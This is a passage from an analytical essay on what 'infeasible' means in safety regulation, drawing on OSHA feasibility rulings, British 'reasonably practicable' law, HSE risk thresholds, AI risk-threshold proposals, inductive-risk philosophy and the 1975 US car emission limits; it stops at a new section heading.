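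OSHA also treats a limit as technologically feasible if engineering controls (such as ventilation) and changes in working practice can achieve it "in most operations most of the time". Taken literally, this condition is weak. A plant would satisfy it if six of its ten operations met the limit 60% of the time and the other four never did, even though the plant would then comply for only 36% of its total operating time. OSHA may not intend that result, but the phrase includes no figure that rules it out.

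There is a good reason to require that "most" operations, rather than "all", be able to comply. If all of them had to be able to, the process with the most difficulty complying would determine the limit for the whole industry, and workers elsewhere would breathe more of the substance than necessary. Requiring only "most" allows a stricter general limit, but workers in the remaining operations then need some other protection. Engineers can report how many operations would comply at each limit, but they can't determine from those numbers how protection should be divided among workers.

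The other protection is usually a respirator, a mask that filters the air a worker breathes. OSHA requires respirators where engineering controls are not enough, but it doesn't count them when it works out the lowest feasible limit. For cadmium, a metal that damages the kidneys and causes lung cancer, OSHA set a limit of 5 µg/m³, although it estimated that 45 years of exposure at that level would still cause 3 to 15 lung cancer deaths per 1,000 workers. One reason it went no lower was that many more employees would have had to wear respirators full time, and it mentioned the effects on comfort, communication and productivity.

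According to *OSHA's Feasibility Policy*, either OSHA may be breaking the law by ignoring a technology it accepts as usable, or it must have more freedom to decide what "feasible" means than people commonly realise.

OSHA can defend leaving respirators out of the calculation on partly technical grounds. In the cotton dust rule it described them as less effective than engineering controls, and some people cannot wear one because it irritates the face or makes breathing difficult. If respirators often fail in use, an engineer has a factual reason to doubt that they will achieve a given limit. But discomfort and lost productivity are costs, and when they help to keep respirators out of the calculation, the technological finding includes a judgement about acceptable cost. That judgement concerns what an employer should ask workers to put up with in exchange for a lower risk of cancer, not whether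 firms can afford respirators.

### The limit on hexavalent chromium

The chromium rule shows how much can depend on that exclusion. Hexavalent chromium is used in pigments, metal plating and stainless steel production, and welding can release it into the air. In 1971 OSHA set a limit of 52 µg/m³ to prevent irritation and damage to the nose. By the late 1980s other regulators and standards organisations had recognised the substance as a carcinogen. According to the Third Circuit's opinion in *Pub Citizen Health v. OSHA*, that federal appeals court found in 2002 that OSHA had unreasonably delayed a new rule and ordered the agency to proceed. OSHA proposed a limit of 1 µg/m³ in 2004 and adopted a limit of 5 µg/m³ in 2006.

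*OSHA's Feasibility Policy* reports the agency's estimate that 45 years of exposure at the old limit would cause 101 to 351 extra lung cancer deaths per 1,000 workers. At the new limit, the estimate was 10 to 45, a risk that OSHA described as "still clearly significant". OSHA gave a technological reason for rejecting the limit of 1, which was that engineering controls and working practices could not achieve it in a substantial number of industries and operations. Welding, the largest industry affected, would have needed respirators on a wide scale.

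| Limit | Exposed workers who would need respirators | Approximate number, out of 558,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 µg/m³ | 3.5% | 19,500 |
| 1 µg/m³ | 9.5% | 53,000 |

A conditional report might have said that employers could keep exposure at or below 1 µg/m³ if about 33,500 more people wore respirators. Someone could then have asked, perhaps by consulting the welders, whether preventing more cancers justified the extra respirator use. There may have been good arguments against the stricter limit, including doubts about how well respirators work over a whole career. But a reader told only that 1 µg/m³ was technologically infeasible would probably assume that nobody knew how to meet that limit.

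For painters of large aircraft parts, OSHA instead required engineering controls to bring the chromium in the air down to 25 µg/m³ and respirators to reduce the workers' exposure to 5 µg/m³. OSHA therefore accepted respirators as a way to meet the limit it had chosen, but not as a reason to choose a lower one.

Accounts differ on whether technology or cost determined OSHA's limit. *OSHA's Feasibility Policy* concludes that technological feasibility did. Driesen says that OSHA rejected stricter limits because they would have destroyed at least one industry. That claim is stronger than OSHA's remarks about electroplating, which concerned the industry's competitive structure, not its survival. OSHA seems to have relied on both technological and economic reasons, and its single verdict of "infeasible" makes it hard to tell how much each mattered.

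OSHA also had to decide which activities an industry could give up. It estimated that complying with the limit of 5 would cost nine industries more than 1% of their revenues and 22 industries more than 10% of their profits. In many of these industries, the expensive welding or plating was rare, and OSHA reasoned that firms could stop doing it. Only six depended on chromium, and OSHA examined those in detail before concluding that they could cope. So OSHA counted abandoning an activity as a way to comply only if the activity was marginal to the business.

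Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, reached a different conclusion about the same workplaces. Its *Post-Hearing Comments on OSHA's Proposed Hexavalent Chromium Rule* argued that even a limit of 0.25 µg/m³ was technologically and economically feasible, because almost half of the workers in electroplating and welding already had exposures that low. This is good evidence that some operations could meet the limit, but weaker evidence that most could, since the other workers might have done jobs where exposure was harder to reduce.

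Public Citizen and a steelworkers' union challenged OSHA's rule in court, and so did an association of electricity companies (OSHA 2007). The challengers on the workers' side argued that OSHA should have set separate limits for different industries instead of one limit for all of them. Driesen reports that the court disagreed and called the uniform limit a "legislative policy decision" that it would uphold if reasonable. That description is accurate, so an important part of the feasibility finding lies outside the engineers' expertise.

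OSHA took a similar approach in 2016, when it lowered the limit for crystalline silica, a mineral dust that scars the lungs. In *North America's Building Trade Unions v. OSHA* (2017), the D.C. Circuit rejected all five of the industry's challenges to that rule, but told OSHA to explain better why it had left out protections for workers whom doctors advise to stop working with the dust.

### Masur and Posner against Driesen

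Masur and Posner (2010), in *Against Feasibility Analysis*, argue that the approach should have "no place in government regulation" and that it produces both too much regulation and too little. OSHA may impose a rule that reduces a risk only slightly at great cost to consumers, as long as no plants close, but it must tolerate a very dangerous practice if a stricter rule would shut the industry down. Masur and Posner would prefer cost-benefit analysis, in which officials put a monetary value on the lives and health that a rule would save and compare that value with the rule's cost.

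Driesen defends the approach with an invented example in which saving one worker from a painful death costs $10 million. If the industry sells a million televisions a year, it can recover the money by adding $10 to the price of each, and hardly anyone will notice. If the same $10 million would close much of the industry, 10,000 people will lose their jobs. A comparison of total costs with total benefits may treat the two cases alike. Driesen thinks the difference matters because a large cost does much more harm when it falls on a few people than when many share it.

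Driesen reports Masur and Posner's reply that job losses may be temporary and that a firm can move workers from a closed plant to an open one. He answers that plant closures account for nearly half of the job losses among long-term employees, and that people who lose a job often remain less happy even after they find another. He admits that none of this shows how many jobs are worth one life, and for that reason he gives the approach only "two cheers".

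Driesen also uses OSHA's own figures for chromium to question whether cost-benefit analysis would give clearer answers.

| Limit (µg/m³) | Cost ($ million) | Benefit in money ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1,762–1,815 | 60–1,587 |
| 0.5 | 996–1,033 | 57–1,496 |
| 1 | 552–570 | 53–1,382 |
| 5 | 273–282 | 36–896 |
| 10 | 165–170 | 25–584 |
| 20 | 109–112 | 13–288 |

For every limit except the strictest, the cost falls within the range of possible benefits, so the figures do not show whether the rule would be worth its cost. Masur and Posner conclude that the best limit probably lies between 1 and 10, a range that includes the limit OSHA chose. The benefit estimates vary widely because the analysts were unsure how many people would fall ill, and because they had to choose how to value a death and how heavily to discount benefits that arrive years later. The cost estimates vary much less,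 but a narrow range can still be inaccurate, as OSHA's experience with cotton dust shows.

Waisman thinks that Driesen reaches the right conclusion for the wrong reason. A dollar taken from each of 100,000 people is still $100,000, so someone who wants to maximise total welfare cannot ignore it. Waisman appeals to fairness instead and compares what individuals gain and lose. Reducing the chromium limit from 10 to 5 lowers a worker's annual risk of fatal lung cancer from 1 in 769 to 1 in 1,521. With OSHA's figure of $6.8 million for each death avoided, the reduction is worth

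$6.8 million × (1/769 − 1/1,521) ≈ $4,400

to each worker. The extra cost is about $112 million, which Waisman expects firms to spread over millions of customers at less than $100 each. He concludes that it would be unfair to refuse the workers this protection, even if a limit of 10 produced the greatest total benefit.

These arguments are about whether the law sets the right cost limit, but they also bear on what "infeasible" means. Masur and Posner object that a feasible rule may not be worth its cost, and that an infeasible rule may be. Neither objection would make sense if "infeasible" in this law simply meant "not achievable at an acceptable cost". Their objections therefore count against the evaluative view, at least in its simplest form and for this statute. The evaluative view would fit much better if Congress had required whatever is "reasonably practicable", as British safety law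 does.

If these critics are right that officials can change the verdict by redrawing an industry's boundaries or by deciding how many closures are too many, then the verdict does not follow from technical facts alone. Driesen, who defends the approach, openly grants this. He points out that an industry could always meet a health goal by shutting down, so the decision to demand only what is feasible "rests primarily on a normative judgment" about unemployment. *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?* (Keating, 2018), which also defends the approach, describes feasible risk reduction as going as far as possible "without killing the activity in question". Both treat the industry's survival as a condition that lawmakers have chosen to impose.

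Driesen's position is closest to the separation view. He distinguishes feasibility analysis from the feasibility principle. Feasibility analysis estimates what the technology can do, what it costs and how many plants would close. Under the feasibility principle, regulators should regulate as strictly as they can without causing widespread closures. People who reject the principle can still use the analysis. Masur and Posner, for instance, say that cost-benefit analysis can take job losses into account, and Driesen replies that this requires estimating the closures first.

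The division between analysis and principle works less well when the principle is vague. The Environmental Protection Agency, which applies similar tests to pollution, once chose a rule that it expected to close 2 of 158 paper mills and rejected stricter versions that it expected to close 4 or 9. Driesen agrees with Masur and Posner that this choice required judgement, because nobody had said how many closures would be "widespread". He suggests that lawmakers could name a figure, such as 10% of plants. Such a figure may well be arbitrary, as Masur and Posner say, but an economist could apply it without endorsing it. It would not help with the welders, because a limit on plant closures doesn't determine whether a respirator counts as a method.

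## How much remaining risk counts as safe enough

OSHA's limit on hexavalent chromium left a cancer risk that the agency itself called significant, so a plant could meet the limit and still be dangerous. Companies that oppose a safety requirement often argue that it is infeasible because zero risk is impossible.

The argument that zero risk is impossible succeeds only against a requirement of zero risk. Let r be the highest risk a requirement allows, and m the lowest risk any available method can achieve. The requirement is infeasible if m > r. If zero risk is impossible, then m > 0, which guarantees that m > r only when r = 0. In the warehouse example, the floor sensors can't meet a limit of zero failures but easily meet a limit of 5.

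Engineers can estimate m from trials, but somebody has to choose r. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues argued in *Acceptable Risk* (1981) that nobody can choose it by looking at the risk alone, because people accept options rather than risks, and each option has costs and benefits as well as some risk. A traveler might choose a flight over a long drive but refuse the same flight if a safer airline offered the same fare, so boarding the plane doesn't mean she has decided that its chance of crashing is acceptable in general.

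On this account, the acceptable level of risk can change even if people's attitude to danger does not. If the camera software were the only safeguard on the market, workers might accept carts that fail to stop 100 times in 100,000. They might reasonably refuse those carts once scanners that fail only 10 times in 100,000 went on sale. A company that calls the remaining risk acceptable has compared it with some alternatives, and its critics can ask which ones it left out.

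### Significant risk and the benzene case

The US Supreme Court considered what "safe" requires in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), a year before the cotton dust decision. OSHA had cut the limit on benzene, a solvent that causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million of air to 1 without estimating how many cases the lower limit would prevent. It reasoned that because nobody had found a safe level of exposure to a carcinogen, it should set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet.

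The Court struck down the new limit by five votes to four, though no opinion had a majority. Justice Stevens, writing for four justices, said that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", since few people would call driving a car or breathing city air unsafe. Before setting a new limit, OSHA had to find that the existing exposure posed a significant risk. Stevens wrote that a one in a billion chance of dying from cancer after drinking chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one in a thousand chance of death from regularly inhaling petrol vapour significant.

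The two examples differ by a factor of a million, and Stevens left OSHA to set the threshold within that range. He added in a footnote that the agency needs substantial evidence for its finding of how large a risk is, but that calling the risk significant rests largely on policy. This is close to the separation view. Justice Marshall, dissenting, found no such threshold in the Act and feared it would prevent OSHA from acting when scientists could not yet measure a danger.

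OSHA has since treated one extra death per 1,000 workers over a working lifetime as clearly significant. In 1987 it readopted the same benzene limit, this time with a numerical estimate of the risk. But the threshold determines only when OSHA may act, and OSHA must stop tightening a limit once going further is infeasible. OSHA estimated that the risk remaining at the chromium limit was at least ten times the one-in-1,000 threshold.

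### "So far as is reasonably practicable"

British law combines the two questions. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires every employer to ensure workers' health and safety "so far as is reasonably practicable". The courts take the meaning of that phrase from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), an appeal about a miner killed by rock that fell from the side of an underground roadway. An earlier Act required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of such roadways unless this was not reasonably practicable.

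The Board argued that if it had to support this roadway, it would have to support every roadway in every mine, which would cost too much. The Court of Appeal rejected the argument because the Board had to support only the roadways that needed it, and had not worked out what supporting them would cost or how much danger this would prevent. Like someone who objects that zero risk is impossible, the Board had shown, at most, that it could not meet a much more demanding requirement than the one in dispute.

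*Being reasonable* (McDonald, 2007) quotes in full Lord Justice Asquith's definition of "reasonably practicable", which is a narrower term than "physically possible". Before any accident happens, the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". She may leave out a precaution only if the risk is insignificant in relation to the sacrifice, a "gross disproportion" that she has the burden of proving.

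The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the Act, tells its inspectors to disregard a firm's size and finances, so that all firms compete on equal terms. Under American feasibility law, the test is instead whether the industry can bear the cost, so the two countries can reach opposite conclusions about the same safeguard. The United States might require a rich industry to spend heavily to reduce a risk that is only just significant, even though a British court would find the expense grossly disproportionate. It also might not impose a rule on a struggling industry with a terrible accident record, even though British law would.

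"Reasonably practicable" is plainly an evaluative term, and so is "infeasible" on the evaluative view. But Asquith defined "reasonably practicable" by contrast with what is physically possible, so the law distinguishes what an owner can do from what she must do. A British engineer who says a safeguard is not reasonably practicable may still agree that it would work.

### The limits of tolerable risk

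HSE also uses numerical limits. It first set them out in 1988 for nuclear power, on the recommendation of Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) applies them more widely, as guidelines for a person's annual risk of death.

| Annual risk of death | HSE's classification |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker | Unacceptable, except for fairly exceptional groups |
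| Above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Unacceptable |
| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable, if as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

If a firm cannot bring an activity's risk below the upper limit, HSE would normally rule the activity out, whatever its benefits. Infeasibility is then a reason to stop the activity, not to relax the requirement. American law protects an industry from a rule that would close it, but HSE's framework does not protect an industry whose risks are above the limit.

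A figure such as "1 in 1,000" means little unless the speaker also gives a period. A worker who faces a 1 in 1,000 risk of death every year for 45 years has a total risk of

1 − 0.999⁴⁵ ≈ 4.4%,

or 44 deaths per 1,000 workers. OSHA's benchmark for a significant risk is 1 death per 1,000 workers over the same period. The two agencies use their figures for different purposes, HSE to identify what it will hardly ever allow and OSHA to identify what it may regulate, so the gap does not mean that British workplaces are more dangerous.

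HSE writes that its boundaries are the outcome of negotiation and reflect "the value preferences of stakeholders and the practicability of possible solutions". It derived the upper limits from the activities that are hardest to control, and most industries do far better. In construction, for example, the annual death rate in 1999/2000 was about 1 in 21,000. Because HSE chose limits that even the most difficult industries could meet, meeting them is poor evidence that a firm could not do more.

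HSE also regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. It based this limit on the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, whose risks ministers had judged just tolerable after improvements. An engineer can calculate whether a chemical works exceeds this rate, but the rate comes from a decision politicians made about one place.

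For some dangerous substances, HSE's procedure came close to the separation view. One committee decided from the scientific evidence whether a safe threshold existed. If it found none, a second committee recommended a maximum exposure, balancing health against cost. The maximum was the level reasonably practicable for the work where exposure was hardest to control, and every employer had to keep exposure as far below it as was reasonably practicable. This avoided OSHA's problem of setting one limit that some operations cannot meet, but each employer had to make a further judgement about cost.

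### What an explosion is worth preventing

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives a worked example of the gross disproportion test. A chemical plant might explode, and the company wants to know how much it should be willing to spend to remove the risk entirely. The calculation is

maximum spending = disproportion factor × yearly chance of explosion × years × value of the harm prevented.

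The disproportion factor is the ratio of cost to benefit above which the disproportion counts as "gross". HSE does not label its inputs as facts or judgements, but most are easy to classify.

| Input | HSE's figure | Fact or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an explosion | 1 in 100,000 a year | Fact, which analysts can only estimate |
| People harmed | 20 killed, 40 permanently injured, 100 seriously injured, 200 slightly injured | Fact, also estimated |
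| Life of the plant | 25 years | Partly fact, partly the company's plans |
| Value of preventing a death | £1,336,800 | Judgement, informed by data on lost output and medical costs |
| Value of preventing each kind of injury | £207,200, £20,500 and £300 | Judgement, informed by similar data |
| Disproportion factor | 10 | Judgement |

The values are from 2003. Preventing the 20 deaths is worth £6,684 (20 × £1,336,800 × 1/100,000 × 25). Preventing the injuries as well brings the total benefit to £9,283. If the factor is 10, the company might have to spend up to about £93,000 to remove a 1 in 4,000 chance of an explosion during the plant's life.

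Suppose the safeguard costs £50,000. It is reasonably practicable with a factor of 10, but a factor of 3 lowers the ceiling to about £28,000, and the company may leave the safeguard out. Two engineers who agree on every detail of the explosion could therefore reach opposite conclusions if they use different factors. Factual uncertainty can also change the conclusion. If the true chance of an explosion is a third of the estimate, the ceiling is only about £31,000 even with a factor of 10. HSE warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and it does not find a company's case for omitting the safeguard compelling if the cost exceeds the ceiling by less than that uncertainty.

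No court has said how to choose the disproportion factor. HSE says in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that it has no formula either, only rules of thumb that date from its evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry. These rules set the factor at up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. Setting a value on preventing a death involves similar choices; HSE doubles the value for cancer, for example.

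Inspectors rarely need such calculations. HSE says that most of its judgements compare what a firm does with established good practice, and it does not let firms use a cost-benefit analysis to argue against good practice unless their alternative is at least as effective. This makes the law easier to apply, but it still relies on the judgements of cost and risk that people made when they established the good practice.

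The acceptable residual risk can also differ between two plants that make the same product. Adding a safeguard to an old plant usually costs more than designing it into a new one, and the old plant has fewer years left to benefit from it. HSE therefore accepts that the old plant may remain more dangerous than the new one even after its owner has done everything reasonably practicable. The acceptable level depends on the options each owner has, as Fischhoff and his colleagues would expect.

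### The Commission's challenge to British law

The European Commission thought British law was too lenient. A European directive of 1989 requires employers to "ensure the safety and health of workers", and its preamble says this aim should not be "subordinated to purely economic considerations". The Commission objected that a British employer could escape responsibility by proving that a precaution would have cost too much. ETUI-REHS, a European trade union research institute, made the same complaint, calling the British test "an economic equation".

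In the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007), neither side claimed that the directive demanded zero risk. The Commission accepted that employers need not guarantee an absolutely safe workplace, but argued that they should answer for any accident there, apart from exceptional or unforeseeable events. The United Kingdom replied that the directive required workplaces to be safe only as far as was proportionate, and that its courts applied the test objectively, without regard to an employer's finances.

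Advocate General Mengozzi proposed a test that would suit the factual view. According to McDonald, he thought the test under the directive was whether it is "objectively speaking, technically feasible to eliminate or reduce a risk". He considered the British test incompatible with the directive because it weighed costs even when an employer could eliminate the danger. He still advised the court to dismiss the case, because the Commission had argued for liability without fault, which he did not think the directive required.

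The court agreed about liability and dismissed the case, holding that the Commission had not proved its claim. It did not adopt Mengozzi's test. The ruling therefore left British law in place without settling whether cost may limit a safety duty.

Mengozzi's test is clear about cost but very demanding. If engineers could remove the risk of the chemical explosion for £50 million, the company would have to pay, although HSE would value the benefit at £9,283. HSE makes a similar objection to rules that require the best technology whatever the circumstances. Such rules would make furniture makers keep their workshops as clean as drug factories. A furniture maker could install a clean room, so we can't reject the requirement by saying that it is not "technically feasible". We think it absurd because the cost is out of proportion to the danger.

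### Risk thresholds for AI

No public authority has set a counterpart to HSE's table for developers of general-purpose AI systems. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung discussed how to create one in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold is a limit on acceptable risk, such as the maximum number of percentage points by which a system may raise the chance of criminals causing a certain amount of economic damage. A capability threshold is an ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, that would make a system too dangerous without further safeguards.

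Koessler and her colleagues think risk thresholds are better founded than capability thresholds but much harder to apply, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to choose capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on the latter. They also think regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign it to define measurable levels of risk and explain which they will accept, but it does not set those levels itself.

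In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that this gap has let AI developers set the acceptable level of risk themselves. They accuse developers and AI safety organisations of using a supposed arms race with China and speculative threats to human existence to justify weaker standards than those for nuclear power and other safety-critical systems. Their main concern is military use, where an error may kill civilians or soldiers.

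Khlaaf and West rely on Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis during the Cold War. For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, or 1 in 10,000, the same as HSE's later limit for the public. His design target was far lower, about a hundredth of the smallest risk everyone faces from natural hazards. Starr thought that technologists in a democracy should only measure risks, and that a society in which experts also decide which risks to accept has become autocratic. Khlaaf and West conclude that an arms race does not require a country to abandon strict limits, since Starr proposed his during one.

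Khlaaf and West also object to how developers use the term "safety case". Engineers traditionally use a safety case to show that a system meets a limit set in advance. Google DeepMind's safety framework refers to a target "set based on a safety case", which they think reverses the order. If a developer derives the target from its own argument about what its safeguards achieve, the target can hardly be infeasible.

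Khlaaf and West cite safety integrity levels, which engineers assign to protective systems such as emergency shutdowns, as an example of a proper threshold. The strictest level allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands. By the 3/p rule, an engineer would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to demonstrate this with 95% confidence. Engineers can often run that many trials on a shutdown valve. For a general-purpose AI model, nobody can say what counts as a "demand" or a "failure" until someone specifies a use. Khlaaf and West therefore reject assessments of a model's safety that do not specify one. If they are right, a developer who says its model cannot meet such a standard may be referring to a requirement that is still incomplete.

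Their case is strongest on who should choose thresholds, and weaker on the claim that thresholds have fallen. They infer the decline from developers' rhetoric and from vague targets such as avoiding "large-scale catastrophe", not from measured risks. Without an agreed threshold for AI, it is hard to say how far anyone has departed from one. They also seem generous in saying that democratic deliberation largely produced the older thresholds, since the one nuclear figure they quote is an engineer's recommendation.

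### When a strict requirement adds risk

Some opponents of strict requirements accept that developers could comply but argue that compliance would make people less safe overall. A strict rule may delay a product that would have saved lives, or it may let less careful rivals take over the market. AI companies often make the second argument.

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves made the argument about delay for driverless cars in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), another RAND study. They compared allowing the cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In most of the futures they modelled, starting earlier saves more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades. The conclusion depends on how quickly people adopt the cars, how quickly the cars improve and whether early use helps them improve.

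In an invented version of the warehouse example, a group of warehouses wants driverless carts to replace forklift trucks, which injure 60 workers a year. Carts with the camera software would injure 40 a year, and carts with scanners would injure 4. The software takes two months to install and the scanners take eight, so a rule that requires scanners keeps the forklifts in use for six more months and causes about 10 extra injuries. After that, the rule prevents 36 injuries a year compared with the software, which makes up for the delay in a little over three months. If the scanners took ten years to develop, the rule would cause about 200 extra injuries before it prevented any.

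The argument about rivals has a similar structure. Suppose the rule drives a share s of the work to firms whose carts injure 100 workers for the same amount of work. The rule increases total injuries only if

4 × (1 − s) + 100 × s > 40,

which means that s must be above 37.5%. Both the share that moves and the rivals' injury rate are empirical matters. So is whether the regulator could apply the rule to the rivals as well, in which case the work would have no less careful firm to go to.

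People who use this argument often supply only one of the facts needed to support it. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*, written for the nuclear industry, acknowledges that uncertainty can add cost and delay to projects. (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", and BAT for "best available techniques".) To conclude that nuclear safety rules cause deaths, someone would also have to establish how long the delays last, what generates the electricity in the meantime and how many people that harms.

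Khlaaf and West reject the premise that adopting military AI faster brings an advantage. They argue that unreliable models give adversaries new ways to attack, so a country that lowers its standards could weaken itself. This is also an empirical claim, and their evidence that the models are vulnerable is stronger than their evidence about which country would gain overall.

Adding up injuries also rests on a non-empirical premise, that more safety for one group can compensate for harm to another. HSE allows this only within limits. If a ventilation fan blows fumes from a factory into the street, HSE subtracts the new risk to the public from the benefit to the workers, because the hazard is the same. If builders have to climb a scaffold to put up a screen that protects passers-by, they face a different hazard, which the employer must reduce separately. HSE rejects the screen only if the danger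 to the builders, properly controlled, would still exceed the danger to the passers-by.

Someone must also decide how widely to look for offsetting risks. HSE says that when it considers whether a railway operator should invest in safety, it cannot ask whether the money would do more good in the National Health Service, because that is a question for the government. A wider comparison might well favour hospitals over railway signals, but the signals would still be feasible because the operator could install them.

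## How sure one must be before saying it cannot be done

A railway operator can prove that signals are feasible by installing them, but an engineer who says that no available scanner will meet a failure limit may have overlooked one that would. She has to decide how much evidence she needs before making that claim. Philosophers call the risk of harm from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one "inductive risk", and some think experts must make value judgements because of it.

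### Rudner's argument

Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the best-known statement of the argument. He did not want to rely on the fact that scientists' values affect which problems they study, because a critic could reply that they choose a problem before the science begins. He looked for a value judgement in scientific reasoning itself:

1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept and reject hypotheses.
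2. No amount of evidence completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it has to be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. Scientists therefore make value judgements as part of their work.

Rudner compared two hypotheses from industrial quality control. A firm should demand very strong evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but it can accept weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Using statisticians' usual significance levels, such as 5%, doesn't avoid the problem of deciding how much evidence is enough, because those levels are conventions, and one of the textbooks he quotes says there is "nothing sacred" about them.

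Rudner's argument is about when to accept a claim, not what makes it true. Whether a scanner can detect a person in time does not depend on how bad a wrong answer would be. A defender of the factual view can therefore accept the whole argument. It is a greater threat to the separation view, which requires experts to report without making value judgements of their own.

### A threshold for saying "infeasible"

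An engineer who wrongly calls a safety requirement infeasible may excuse a developer from a safeguard it could have built. If she wrongly treats the requirement as feasible, she may help impose a rule that nobody can meet. Decision theory offers a way to compare the two errors.

Suppose a regulator will drop the requirement if the engineer calls it infeasible and will enforce it if she doesn't. Let p be the probability, on her evidence, that the requirement really is infeasible. Let E be the loss from wrongly excusing the developer and I the loss from imposing an impossible rule, and suppose that a correct decision causes no loss. Her expected loss is (1 − p) × E if she says "infeasible" and p × I if she doesn't. Saying it is the better choice when (1 − p) × E is less than p × I, which simplifies to

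p > E ÷ (E + I).

Suppose she is 80% sure that no scanner can meet the limit by the deadline, and the managers of two warehouses ask her whether it can be met. In one warehouse the carts run among the workers, and in the other they run in a fenced storage area that people seldom enter. All the figures are invented.

| | Carts among workers | Carts in a fenced store |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from wrongly excusing the owner (E) | £9 million | £0.5 million |
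| Loss from an impossible rule (I) | £1 million | £2 million |
| Threshold for saying "infeasible" | 90% | 20% |
| Expected loss if she says it | £1.8 million | £0.1 million |
| Expected loss if she doesn't | £0.8 million | £1.6 million |

She should call the requirement infeasible for the fenced store but not for the other warehouse, even though she has the same evidence about the same scanners. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses, but somebody has to measure injuries and closures on a single scale to state that ratio.

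She may also be able to put off the decision until after a further trial. For the carts that run among workers, a trial that settled the question would remove an expected loss of £0.8 million, so it would be worth running if it cost less than that, including the cost of the delay.

With a threshold of 20%, the formula implies that an engineer who is only 25% sure that the requirement is infeasible should call it infeasible, even though she thinks it can probably be met. Nobody would regard that as an honest report. She could justifiably say "do not impose this rule", which is advice about what to do. It seems she can use the calculation to decide what to recommend, but it is less clear that she should use it to decide what to assert.

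### Reporting the probability instead

Jeffrey (1956) replied to Rudner by distinguishing between accepting a hypothesis and acting on it. He thought someone could have a child vaccinated against polio without treating it as certain that the vaccine contains no live virus, by weighing the probability that it does against the benefits of vaccination. Scientists could then report probabilities and never accept or reject a hypothesis. He also argued that people may use one hypothesis in many decisions with different stakes, so no single threshold for accepting it would suit them all. Both warehouses can use the engineer's figure of 80%, even though her verdict suits only one of them.

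Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 80% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 80%, and must have decided that she had enough evidence for it. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that being 80% confident is a state of mind that doesn't require accepting a further hypothesis about probabilities.

Jeffrey's reply is convincing for an ideal reasoner whose confidence always has an exact value. Dressel (2022), in *Inductive risk*, concludes that inductive risk does not force such a reasoner to make value judgements in a way that undermines the ideal of value-free science. He finds the argument from inductive risk more successful as a claim about what she should do. Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive risk*, also defends Jeffrey's reply, partly because letting values into scientific reasoning conflicts with principles of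 science ethics. But working engineers seldom have exact probabilities, and they often have to answer by a fixed date, as American officials did in 1972.

### The 1975 car emission limits

At the end of 1970, the US Congress required carmakers to cut two pollutants, hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, by at least 90% from the levels it allowed for 1970 models. For 1975 models, this meant at most 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, and cars had to stay within these limits for 50,000 miles. Congress knew that the industry might fail, so it allowed manufacturers to ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a one-year suspension. The head of the agency could grant one only if he found that

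- the suspension was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare
- the companies had made all good-faith efforts to comply
- the applicant had "established" that effective technology was not available in time
- a study by the National Academy of Sciences, and other information, had not indicated that it was.

Ford, General Motors, Chrysler, International Harvester and Volvo applied in the spring of 1972. According to the D.C. Circuit's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), manufacturers and their suppliers had tested 500 vehicles. Only one, an experimental Chrysler, had met both limits, and nobody had driven it for 50,000 miles. The Academy had found that the necessary technology was "not available at this time", though it thought the larger manufacturers might succeed under certain conditions.

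William Ruckelshaus, who headed the EPA, refused the suspension in May 1972. He thought the companies could probably comply by fitting a catalytic converter, a device in which metals such as platinum turn pollutants in the exhaust into less harmful gases. Because few cars with the best converters had travelled far, the agency had to predict how they would perform later. It used the formula

emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor.

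The agency put the Chrysler's hydrocarbon emissions at 0.27 grams per mile after 4,000 miles. It applied a deterioration factor of 0.67, which gives 0.18 grams at 50,000 miles, below the limit of 0.41. The Academy had used a factor of 2.5, which would give 0.68 grams, above the limit. The agency had assumed that owners would replace the converter once, which may explain some of the difference. But a factor below 1 means that a car gets cleaner as it ages, and the agency reached 0.67 only after leaving out some readings that it blamed on malfunctions elsewhere in the car.

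The agency's other predictions had similar problems. For a Ford, it also predicted that emissions would fall as the car aged, and never explained why. General Motors had hardly tested the preferred type of converter, so the agency took the untreated emissions of a General Motors engine and calculated what they would be with converters that others had tested mainly on Fords.

### How the court weighed the two errors

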